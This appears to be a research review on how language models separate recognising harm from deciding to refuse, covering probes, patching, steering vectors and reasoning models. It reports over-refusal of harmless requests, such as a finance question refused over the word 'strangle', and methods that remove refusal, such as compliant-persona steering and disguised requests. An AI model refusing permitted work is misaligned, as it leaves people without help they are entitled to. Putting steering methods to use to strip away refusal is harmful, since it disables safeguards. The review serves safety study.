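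Most prompts can't settle the question, because harm and refusal go together in them. The useful ones are harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. For each layer and token, the researchers averaged the activations on refused harmful requests and on answered harmless ones. They then scored the activation $h$ of a new request:

$$s(h)=\cos\big(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h,\mu_{\text{answered harmless}}\big)$$

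An activation with a cosine of 0.8 to the refused harmful group and 0.5 to the other group scores 0.3, so it is nearer the first. A harmful request that the model answers should score above 0 at a token that represents harm and below 0 at a token that represents the decision to refuse.

Activations at the last token of the request mostly clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it, while those at the last token of the full prompt clustered by whether the model refused. The clustering by refusal appeared from the early layers on in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2.

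In one case of over-refusal, Llama-3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about finance. Refused questions of this kind generally scored as harmless at the last request token, so the refusal probably came from something superficial, such as the word "strangle", rather than from a mistaken judgement of harm.

The researchers also averaged the score at the last request token over all layers and used its sign to classify requests. Its accuracy on the two kinds of mismatch shows how often the explanation works:

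| Model | Refused harmless requests, classified as harmless | Answered harmful requests, classified as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The account works well for over-refusal, but the idea that a model registers harm and complies anyway has good support only in Llama-2. In the other two models, the classifier did little better than chance on answered harmful requests, so in many of these cases the model may not have registered the harm. The researchers point out that a cutoff of 0 may also be wrong. Because the models refused nearly everything in two of the three harmful datasets, many of the answered requests came from the third, whose harms may be milder.

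The over-refusal results may look somewhat stronger than they should. The refused questions came from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound harmful, and the pool of prompts used for the harmless average included other XSTest questions. A refused question could therefore be close to that average because of its style. But style can't explain why the same questions were closer to the other group's average at the prompt-end token, where the averages came from the same kinds of prompts.

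Further evidence comes from training. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests, its harm scores on such requests hardly changed.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Subtracting the two averages at the last request token gives a harmfulness direction, and subtracting them at the last prompt-end token gives a refusal direction. In Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, while activations on refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama-3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective at causing refusals in the other two models.

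If recognising harm normally leads to refusal, both directions should induce refusal, so this result can't be used to distinguish them. The researchers devised a test in which the two should produce opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A harmless request should get "No". A direction that makes the request seem harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model decline should leave it at "No".

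In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction on harmless requests changed many answers to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally didn't. On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. The other models gave similar results.

However, "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a way of declining, so the refusal direction may promote the word regardless of how the model judges the request. Subtracting this direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which is consistent with this explanation. The test is therefore good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect the model's judgement of harm. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would be better.

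Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test in two newer models. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama result did not hold in a stricter version of the test, which matched the vectors' lengths and included a random direction for comparison. In that version, the harm direction reversed no answers and even pushed them towards "safe". Large vectors can disturb a model whatever they represent, so the vector's size may have caused the original 23%. Reblitz-Richardson now bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. The Llama failure shows why the earlier results need the same control, though it doesn't refute them, since they came from other models.

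The harmfulness direction also varies more with the type of harm than the refusal direction does. The paper that introduced the test computed both directions for each of several categories, such as hate speech and physical harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. A model would need to represent different harms differently, but it could use one decision to decline for all of them. Topic remains a confound, though, because the harmfulness direction is taken at the last request token, which is closer to the words that name the harm.

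### Where the two directions meet and separate

*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measured how similar the two directions are in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama, the similarity peaks around layer 12 of 32, then drops to its lowest between layers 20 and 28. This may be because the tokens at the end of the prompt first receive the judgement of harm from the request and later layers turn it into a decision, but the similarity alone can't establish that order.

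In the earlier steering results for Llama-3 8B, which also has 32 layers, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9 and the refusal direction at layer 11. If the two Llama models peak at similar layers, these two vectors were more alike than a low average over all layers suggests.

Qwen has no such peak. The similarity between its two directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, then rises sharply at the very end. The mid-depth coupling found in Llama therefore does not hold for all models, and others may connect harm and refusal differently.

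A more basic difficulty is that Chua and colleagues computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token. The end of a request and the end of a chat template are very different positions, and a model could represent the same information along different directions at each. Reblitz-Richardson's results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, show how much position can matter. A harm direction and a refusal direction both taken at the end of the request had a cosine similarity of 0.977, because the prompts used for them overlapped so heavily. The similarity was 0.16 when the refusal direction came from a later token.

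To separate content from position, Chua and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the first 32 tokens of replies. In a late layer of Llama, each was similar to its counterpart from the prompt, while the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly at right angles. This is the expected result if content matters more than position. In the same layer of Qwen, however, the directions from replies had a similarity of about 0.3 with their counterparts from the prompt and 0.69 with each other.

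Chua and colleagues report much the same structure in five model families. But they chose which layers to examine using a score that is higher when harm and refusal are far apart and when the directions from prompts and replies agree. This way of choosing layers favours the pattern they found.

The directions from replies add an important case to the evidence on models that register harm yet comply. For some disguised requests that got past a model's refusal, the harm signal was weak while the model processed the request but strong while it wrote the harmful reply. The recognition came too late, or had too little influence, to stop the reply.

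### Training the two directions together

If models comply because recognition fails to trigger refusal, training could try to connect the two. Chua and colleagues do this with small additional weights (LoRA), applied so that harmful prompts activate both directions. On a harmful prompt, part of the training loss is

$$L_h=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last request token and the harmfulness direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last prompt-end token and the refusal direction, and $m$ is the level that both should reach. If $m$ were 0.5, a harmful prompt with $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$ would have a loss of 0.4, all of it because the model recognised the harm without moving towards refusal. On harmless prompts, the loss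 penalises any positive value. Similar terms apply to the replies. Two more terms train the model to write refusals and to keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

The researchers train in late layers, where the directions are well separated, and recompute the directions as the model changes. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions are more similar in the trained layers and in those that follow. The table compares the result with the original model and with SFT on the same prompts. Harmful requests answered are an average over four ways of disguising them, and CoCoNot is another test that includes harmless requests:

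| Model | Training | Harmful requests answered | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

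SFT made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. HARC also made them refuse more harmful requests, but they refused fewer harmless ones on three of the four over-refusal measures. This is consistent with refusal now depending more closely on recognised harm.

The coupling may not have caused the improvement. The SFT models were trained without the term that keeps harmless answers close to the original, and that term alone might prevent much over-refusal. The loss also raises the two directions separately on the same prompts, with no term linking them, so training the refusal direction alone might have worked almost as well. Chua and colleagues did test versions trained only on prompts or only on replies. These reduced harmful replies about as much as the full method but over-refused more.

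The training also depends on the model already recognising harm. It helped least against a disguise that left almost no harm signal at the request, because there was little to strengthen. Further training on harmful examples can also undo the benefit of this training.

### Narrow harm or broader moral content

A model might recognise harm by detecting a fairly narrow cue, or by drawing on much of what it represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tried to find out which of these refusal depends on, mainly by activation patching in OLMo-3 7B. The prompts were pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as asking for help embezzling an employer's money and asking for help managing it honestly.

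Patching between the two requests changes the component of the model's activation along the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson then restricted the patch to a few directions that separate moral from neutral texts, and measured what share of the full effect remained. To compare moral judgement with approval, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the calculation for a direction that separates approval from disapproval.

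Patching one moral direction transferred almost none of either effect. Patching 16 transferred 66% of the effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal, and the refusal figure stopped rising after three directions. Patching the harm direction alone transferred 33% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on the model's representation of harm and depends little on its other moral representations.

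That is the best-supported result in the paper, but the harm direction reproduces only a third of the full effect on refusal, so most of what moves the refusal direction remains unidentified. The difference between judgement and refusal is also uncertain. On a related measure it was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. By the paper's estimate, a clear answer would require about 140 pairs, and only 42 were available.

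The other three models don't all agree with OLMo:

| Model | What refusal seems to depend on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Harm | Patching with 42 pairs |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Harm | Similarity between directions, no patching |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content | Patching at an earlier layer |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unresolved | Patching with 19 pairs |

The GPT-OSS result is correlational. While the model reasoned, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the remaining moral content. The Llama and Qwen results come from interventions, but Reblitz-Richardson treats them as a consistency check and considers only the OLMo experiment a full causal test.

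In Llama, the moral directions transferred 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while harm alone transferred 59% of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson measured this at layer 12, rather than the layer 16 used for OLMo, because Llama seems to settle on refusal before layer 16. At layer 12, OLMo's figures were 43% for refusal and 53% for judgement, much closer together than at layer 16, so the choice of layer may explain part of the contrast between the models. In Qwen, the moral directions transferred 54% of the effect on refusal, compared with 38% for harm alone. This suggests that refusal in Qwen depends on more than a single harm cue, but there were too few pairs to tell whether it uses moral content as broadly as judgement does.

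### Persona and refusal

If the model decides whether to refuse in a separate step from recognising harm, factors other than harm could also influence that decision. One possible influence is persona, the character that the model attributes to the user or adopts itself.

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied how the perceived character of the user affects refusal. Llama 2 13B Chat answered 39% of 100 harmful requests whose wording made the harm less obvious. Adding a refusal vector lowered this to 32%, while adding a vector for a selfish user lowered it to 23%. Changing the perceived user also had a larger effect than steering refusal directly when the goal was to raise the answer rate. The comparison may understate what refusal vectors can do, because this one was derived from the answer letters of multiple-choice questions, a method that Panickssery and colleagues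 had found weak in free-form replies.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a method that turns activations into text, and found that some personas led the model to interpret dangerous requests more charitably. A user persona may therefore affect how the model recognises harm, before any decision to refuse.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (June 2026) examines how a model's own persona affects refusal. Steering Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a compliant character lowered refusal of harmful requests from 97% to 2% in Llama and from 69% to 32% in Qwen, though many of the replies that weren't refusals were incoherent or off topic. The researchers then tried to restore refusal by also adding the refusal direction. Adding it in a late layer raised refusal to 43% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, and adding it in two late layers raised refusal to 66% in Llama. Adding it in an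 earlier layer didn't help, with refusal at 3% in Llama and 23% in Qwen. The researchers conclude that the model still computes refusal, but that the persona keeps it from expressing the result.

The order of the interventions may be a simpler explanation. The early refusal vector was added to the residual stream before the persona vector, and the late one after it, so the late vector may have succeeded because it was added last. The early vector may also have damaged the generated text. A safety classifier flagged 98% of Llama's replies in that condition as unsafe, but a judge that scored harmful information found almost none (0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3).

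The researchers put most weight on a different test, in which removing the persona direction brought refusal in Llama back to 97%. But they removed the direction in the same layer where they had just added it, which largely undoes the edit. Removing it two layers later still restored 86%, whereas removing a random direction there restored nothing. This shows that the persona vector's effect depends on its direction, but not that persona controls refusal in an unsteered model.

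A result on harmless prompts gives some support to the idea that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps. With the persona vector and the late refusal vector both applied, neither model refused any of 50 harmless questions. The refusal vector wasn't causing refusals indiscriminately, so the models must still have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. It isn't clear whether that remaining difference lay in the recognition of harm or in a weakened decision to refuse.

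The compliant persona may also not be a persona at all. The researchers computed its vector by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to withhold information, deflect and refuse, so it may partly be a refusal vector with its sign reversed. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, which the researchers take as evidence that it doesn't directly cancel that direction. But vectors for different kinds of refusal can also lie at wide angles to each other and still control the same behaviour, so low similarity doesn't rule out a reversed refusal vector. A persona vector computed without any instructions about refusing would be a fairer test.

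## Which layers, tokens and components carry refusal

If recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps, they may happen at different layers and tokens. To locate them, researchers take activations from a chat model's run on a request it refuses and patch them into its run on a similar harmless request, one layer and token position at a time.

### Reading a grid of layers and positions

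The two prompts should match token by token, except for the words that make one of them harmful. In an early experiment on Llama-2 7B Chat, researchers completed the sentence "Tell me how to make a ..." with 16 harmful objects, such as a gun, and 16 harmless ones, such as a pie. Some objects take more tokens than others, so the researchers added padding at the start so that every object's last token had the same position. They measured refusal as the logit for "Sorry" minus the logit for "Sure".

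They patched the residual stream at each combination of layer and position and plotted the scores as a grid. They expected strong effects in two areas. Patching the object's token in the early layers amounts to replacing "pie" with "gun", so the model processes a different request. Patching the last token of the prompt in the late layers copies a nearly finished prediction of "Sorry". Neither effect shows how the model gets from the object to the refusal.

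Patches also worked in a third, unexpected area, at the first token of the marker that closes the user's turn, in layers 5 to 15. This is a template token, so its information about the object must have come through attention. When the researchers patched only this token, in layer 9, the model refused but still identified the request as being about a pie. The patch had therefore transferred something like "this is harmful" or "refuse this" without the harmful object.

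Most of this effect came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Copying the outputs of six heads at the template token pushed Llama-2 towards refusing, and doubling their contribution made the refusals explicit. But the model still refused harmful requests with these heads disabled. The six heads are therefore sufficient to induce refusal but not necessary for it, and Llama-2 must have other ways to produce it.

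### The token after the harmful word

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, made a similar grid for Qwen2.5-3B, using pairs such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". Each patch covered three consecutive layers. They measured how strongly the model predicted "I'm sorry" and checked whether it wrote a complete refusal. The second check mattered because some patches made the model open with "I'm" and continue with "happy" instead of "sorry".

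Patching tokens before the harmful word had no effect because the two prompts are identical up to that point. At the harmful word, patches worked from the early layers on. At the next token, the question mark, they did little in the early layers but had their strongest effect in the middle ones. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last token of the prompt. An average over 40 pairs, aligned at the harmful word, showed the same pattern. In this average, the most effective layer also became deeper with each later token, as if the information were moving up through the layers as it moved along the prompt.

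Hu and colleagues compared patching just after the harmful word with patching at the end of the prompt, using 160 prompt pairs in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. When the patch covered one token and three layers, patching after the harmful word made Llama refuse more than 60% of the harmless requests at the best layer, while patching the last token reached only about 30%. When the patch covered six tokens, patching at the end was slightly more effective. However, the prompts were so short that the six-token window at the end also included the token after the harmful word, so this version doesn't separate the two positions.

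They conclude that the model builds its refusal right after the harmful word, and that methods limited to the last token miss the strongest signal. Arditi and colleagues, for example, take candidate directions only from the tokens at the end of the prompt.

However, a stronger effect at an earlier token doesn't show that the model decides there. An activation patched early in the prompt can affect every later token, whereas a patch at the last token leaves all the earlier tokens still describing a cake. The question mark is also the last token of the request, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations mostly reflect harm rather than the decision to refuse. The patch may therefore make the model mistake the cake for something dangerous, and the decision may follow later. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches test only whether an activation is sufficient.

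### Reading a signal, changing it and computing it

The location of refusal can mean where a researcher can read the signal from the activations, where changing it alters the reply, or where the model computes it. Suppose layer 10 computes that a request calls for a refusal and adds (0,3) to the residual stream at the last token. If no later layer removes the signal, a probe can detect it in every layer from 11 on, and a patch in any of those layers can transfer it, even though only layer 10 computed it. A probe can also detect the signal at a token where changing it has no effect, because later layers receive the same information from other tokens.

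Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, show that how well a direction can be read from a layer's activations can be a poor guide to how much changing it there affects refusal. They studied five models in which a speech component passes spoken requests to a text model that already refuses. In each tested layer, they computed a difference in means between harmful and harmless spoken requests, then tested the effect of removing it from that layer alone. They measured the first-token margin, which compares the logits of words that open refusals with those of words that open answers.

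In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing directions lowered the refusal margin most in roughly the second half of the text model's 28 layers. Removing random directions had almost no effect in any layer, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the drop. In layer 8, the direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing it there had only about a seventieth of the effect it had in layer 16. A probe alone would have made the two layers look equally important.

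After removing the direction in layer 16, Foo and Lee restored each request's original component along it, which recovered 95% of the lost margin. Doing the same with a random direction recovered none of it. Adding the direction on harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24, more than the average margin of 6.85 on harmful requests, whereas adding a random direction lowered it by 0.24.

Part of the effect comes from the wording of the prompts. The harmless requests were built from templates, while the harmful ones were phrased naturally. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally phrased harmless requests, the effect in layer 16 shrank to a quarter of its original size, though it was still far larger than the effect in layer 8. They also warn that the margin doesn't determine the reply. Shifts of similar size changed most refusals in Qwen2.5-Omni but none in another model.

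They also do not claim that the second half of the model computes refusal, since later layers may compensate for a change in one early layer. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together had 85% of the effect of doing so at layer 16 alone. This could reflect such compensation, but layer 15 also had a large effect by itself.

Results from other methods fit this distinction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that refusal features are most active at the prompt-end tokens and that their activity drops sharply when those tokens are left out, so these tokens are a good place to read the refusal signal. The models also refuse less without them, but the researchers attribute this to the unfamiliar format, which makes it weaker evidence that the decision to refuse forms there.

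When Nguyen and colleagues patched the residual stream layer by layer, the effect peaked in late layers in all three model families they tested. As with any late patch, this is weak evidence of where refusal arises. The same is true when a refusal vector added in a late layer overrides a persona.

### Ending a refusal and restoring one

If refusal depended on a single place, copying an activation there from an answered prompt should end a refusal, and copying one from a refused prompt should restore it. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* tests this in Qwen2.5-7B with harmless questions that have two options, A and B. One version of the prompt asks for the correct letter. The other tells the model to withhold the answer for safety reasons and write "REFUSE". The researchers use these artificial refusals because they need two runs that match position by position, which ordinary harmful requests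 don't provide.

A patch at the last position of the prompt was enough to make the refusing model give the correct letter every time, although half of those replies still contained a refusal phrase. The reverse patch never produced a refusal at that position alone. The table shows what happened when the researchers copied activations from the refusing run into the answering run at more positions. Without a patch, the model answered every question:

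| Positions patched | Layer 16: correct answers | Layer 16: refusals | Layer 22: correct answers | Layer 22: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 50% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Last two | 17% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Last three | 0% | 84% | 0% | 17% |
| Last four | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last three positions are the tokens that open the assistant's turn. At layer 16, patching all three restored refusal in 84% of cases, but adding a fourth position, just before that turn, completely undid the effect. The result therefore depends on which positions are patched as well as how many. The researchers interpret this reversal as interference between positions, but they did not test every combination.

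No single position was enough to rebuild the refusal in these results, which counts against refusal having a single location. The results would make sense if a refusal needed several tokens to carry compatible signals, because changing one signal would break the combination, but restoring only one would leave the others missing. In layer 26, patching the last position stopped all correct answers but produced no refusals, so suppressing an answer and writing a refusal also seem to have different requirements.

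The paper's main measure, which of the two letters has the higher logit at the last position, supports the asymmetry less well than the replies do. Patching towards an answer raised the share of correct letters from 50% to 100%, and patching towards refusal lowered it from 100% to 50%. The researchers count the difference between the two results as a gap. But an unpatched refusing run also scores 50%, so on this measure patching towards refusal fully reproduced the refusing state.

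The length of the reply might also explain some of the asymmetry. An answer is complete after one letter, while a refusal may take several tokens, and after the first one the model still reads a prompt that asks for an answer. As a control, the researchers replaced the refusal instruction with an instruction to give the wrong letter. Patches at one position then worked in both directions. When the reply had to be a full sentence, patches could still switch the first letter either way, but the patched model completed the exact sentence for the wrong letter 100% of the time, compared with 17% for the correct letter. So longer replies can create an asymmetry without any refusal, though this one was in the opposite direction to the asymmetry seen with refusal.

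More realistic requests gave a weaker version of the main result. In 66 selected free-form cases, copying activations from refused requests restored refusal 45% of the time at layer 16, 2% at layer 22 and never at layer 26, while the opposite patch worked about equally well at all three layers. Patching one position restored refusal in 17% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and in none for Mistral-7B and two Gemma 4 models, although it could end refusals in all four. In two larger Qwen models, such patches changed no replies in either direction, and only the measure based on letter logits gives evidence of an asymmetry.

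### Single heads and larger groups

The same study looked for a component that carries refusal by itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time, then all the attention outputs in a layer, then all its MLP outputs. None of these patches had an effect in either direction, although copying the full residual stream at the same positions did. No single head restored refusal in any of the four Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

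*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar result for refusals of harmless requests. Patching a single attention head at the last token changed at most 3 of 49 such refusals, and the paper concludes that refusal depends on circuits spread over several layers.

This is compatible with the result from Llama-2, where six heads together induced refusal. If each head contributes a sixth of what is needed, patching them one at a time would have little effect. The safety neurons in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* were also effective as a large group. Tests at the last token could also have missed the relevant heads, because the Llama-2 heads acted at a template token in early to middle layers. In models that reason before answering, the reasoning tokens are additional positions to search.

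### The connections that carry a steering vector's effect

Steering makes it easier to trace a refusal forwards, because the researcher knows where the change enters the model. Cheng and colleagues compared runs on the same prompt with and without a steering vector, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. The two runs have identical tokens and identical activations up to the steering layer, so researchers don't need to construct pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that match word for word.

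The researchers extended patching to whole replies by letting the steered model write a reply and then giving that text to both the steered and unsteered runs. Suppose the request is for a soup recipe and the steered model begins "I cannot". At the first position, the steered run predicts "I" and the unsteered run predicts "Here", so the measure is the logit for "I" minus the logit for "Here". Both runs then read "I", and the researchers compare the runs' predictions for the next token. They skip positions where both runs predict the same token, because the vector hasn't changed the prediction there.

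Cheng and colleagues treated the model as a network of connections, each carrying the output of one component to the input of a later one. Qwen3 8B has 195,865 connections after the steering layer, too many to patch one by one on every reply. So they estimated each connection's effect from gradients, averaged over ten steering strengths between zero and the full vector. They then built a circuit, a part of the network that might carry the behaviour by itself, from the connections with the largest estimated effects.

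To test a circuit, they steered the model but gave every connection outside the circuit its unsteered value. They then computed faithfulness, which works like the recovered share. If the logit difference between "I" and "Here" is −4 without steering, 6 with steering and 4.5 with only the circuit steered, the circuit recovers 8.5 of the 10 points, or 85%. Cheng and colleagues used 85% as their threshold, and these circuits reached it on average:

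| Model | Connections after the steering layer | Connections in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The connections outside the circuit recovered almost nothing by themselves. Steering therefore acts through a small part of the network, though even the smallest circuit has 900 connections.

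The circuits also suggest that different refusal directions may work through a shared mechanism. In Gemma and Llama, the difference-in-means vector and the two trained vectors had low cosine similarities (0.10 to 0.42), but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. Overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number in the smaller circuit. Two random circuits that each contained 10% of the connections would overlap by about 10%.

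This is what we would expect from a single control, but it is less clear that the circuit is specific to refusal. Cheng and colleagues compared it with random circuits, but not with the circuit of a vector for another behaviour, such as writing in French. Such a circuit might use many of the same connections. None of the three vectors came from refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

### Attention scores and attention values

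Almost none of the strongest connections in the circuits led to the parts of attention that determine which tokens to read from, which is a clue about how the vector acts. For each available position, an attention head computes a score, which sets how much it reads from there, and a value, which is the information it can bring over. The scores add up to 1. If a head gives "soup" a score of 0.7 and "recipe" a score of 0.3, its output is 0.7 times the value at "soup" plus 0.3 times the value at "recipe".

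To find out which of these matters for steering, Cheng and colleagues froze each in turn. For every token of the reply, they ran the model without steering, saved its attention scores in all layers, and then ran the steered model with the saved scores. They did the same with the values. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution to the values or to the MLP inputs, leaving its indirect effects in place. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the steered models refused, as counted by set phrases:

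| Model | Normal steering | Scores frozen | Values frozen | Direct effect on values removed | Direct effect on MLPs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 97% | 43% | 65% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 86% | 1% | 11% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98% | 93% | 51% | 81% | 38% |

Across these tests and the corresponding ones on harmful requests, freezing the scores reduced the steering effect by an average of 8.83%, and freezing the values reduced it by an average of 64%. The vector therefore works mainly by changing what the heads pass on and through its effect on the MLPs, and depends little on changing where the heads read from.

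The way the vector is added helps explain this. Let $a_{ij}$ be the score that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$, $h_j$ the activation there, and $W$ the matrix that turns an activation into the head's contribution to the residual stream. If the researcher adds the same vector $s$ at every position and the scores stay fixed, then, leaving out normalisation,

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,W(h_j+s)=\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,Wh_j+Ws$$

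The scores add up to 1, so the extra term is $Ws$ wherever the head reads from. A head that reads entirely from "soup" passes on the same extra vector as one that reads entirely from "recipe".

In an ordinary refusal, by contrast, the information about harm starts at a few words and attention has to carry it to the end of the prompt, so freezing the attention scores might disrupt refusal much more. Researchers could check this by adding a vector only at the harmful word, or by freezing the scores while patching between two prompts.

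Cheng and colleagues also converted the extra vectors $Ws$ into token scores to see which words they promote. In Gemma, one head promoted words related to forbidding for all three steering vectors, including a trained vector that promoted no meaningful words when converted directly. They displayed selected words from each head's top 20, so the examples look tidier than the full lists.

Much of each steering vector is redundant. Zeroing the entries estimated to be least important preserved most of the steering effect, even when this removed about 85% of entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Zeroing up to about 40% of entries at random also preserved most of the effect. The entries kept by importance overlapped between the three vectors more than chance would predict, which may partly explain why such different vectors affect the same circuit.

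Cheng and colleagues did not examine in detail what the MLPs do, although the table shows that they matter a great deal. Their circuits also start at the layer where the researcher adds the steering vector, so they omit the earlier layers. In an unsteered refusal, those layers have to produce from the request the signal that the vector otherwise supplies.

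## Refusal in models that reason before answering

Most of the models discussed so far begin their reply right after the prompt-end tokens. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought that works through the request, then writes an answer. Whether it refuses could be determined at the prompt-end tokens, partway through the reasoning, or at the tokens that close the reasoning and open the answer. Researchers can compute a steering vector from the activations at any of these places and add it while the model reasons, while it answers, or throughout.

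### How far the reasoning fixes the outcome

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether a model's reasoning affects refusal. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline requests and sampled five chains of thought for each request, then five answers for each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the reasoning had no effect, answers that follow the same chain should vary as much as answers that follow different chains.

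Three of the models learned to reason by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. GPT-OSS-20B learned through reinforcement learning, and its training also taught it to reason about written safety rules. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores, averaged over requests:

| Model | All answers to a request | Answers after the same chain |
|---|---|---|
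| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain roughly halved the variation in the two DeepSeek models and nearly eliminated it in GPT-OSS. Part of the drop is arithmetic and would occur even if the reasoning had no influence. For example, if 24 of the 25 answers to a request are refusals and one, by chance, is not, the standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196. Within the five groups, it is 0.4 in one and 0 in the other four, which averages 0.08.

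Results for individual requests are better evidence. For some requests, the model always refused after certain reasoning chains and always complied after others. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 such requests for each of the two models they examined further, the DeepSeek Llama model and GPT-OSS. If each answer were an independent coin toss, all five chains would each produce five matching answers for only about one request in a million. The prompt was the same in every run, so the written reasoning must have determined the answer.

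To find which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers cut the chains after each sentence and had the model complete the rest ten times from each cut. The outcome was often fixed after the first sentence in the DeepSeek Llama model, but more gradually in GPT-OSS. The two models differ in size as well as training, so distillation may not explain the difference.

The wording of the first sentence could matter a great deal. In the published examples, openings that report what "the user" or "someone" is asking almost always led to refusal, while other openings with nearly the same meaning often didn't. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in the DeepSeek Qwen model, which learned from the same larger model. But Yamaguchi and colleagues selected these requests because the reasoning decided the outcome, and the wording probably matters less on most requests.

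### Signals before the reasoning starts

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) think that reasoning contributes little to refusal. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, they trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B to predict from the activation at the first reasoning token whether the model would refuse. Given a random refused request and a random answered one, the probe scored the refused one higher 84% to 95% of the time. The word at that position predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activation. Probes at earlier positions did poorly over most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end.

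These results are compatible with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues. A model computes the same activations each time it reads a given prompt, so if it refuses a request in 60% of runs, no probe on those activations can predict the outcome of a single run with more than 60% accuracy. But when most requests are clear cases, a probe can do well overall by recognising the kinds of request that the model usually refuses.

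Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and sampled eight answers from each shortened version. The answers agreed closely even with only the first 20% of the reasoning. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome. However, their description suggests that the model had to answer directly from the shortened text. If so, the eight answers could agree with each other and still differ from the answers the model gives after its full reasoning.

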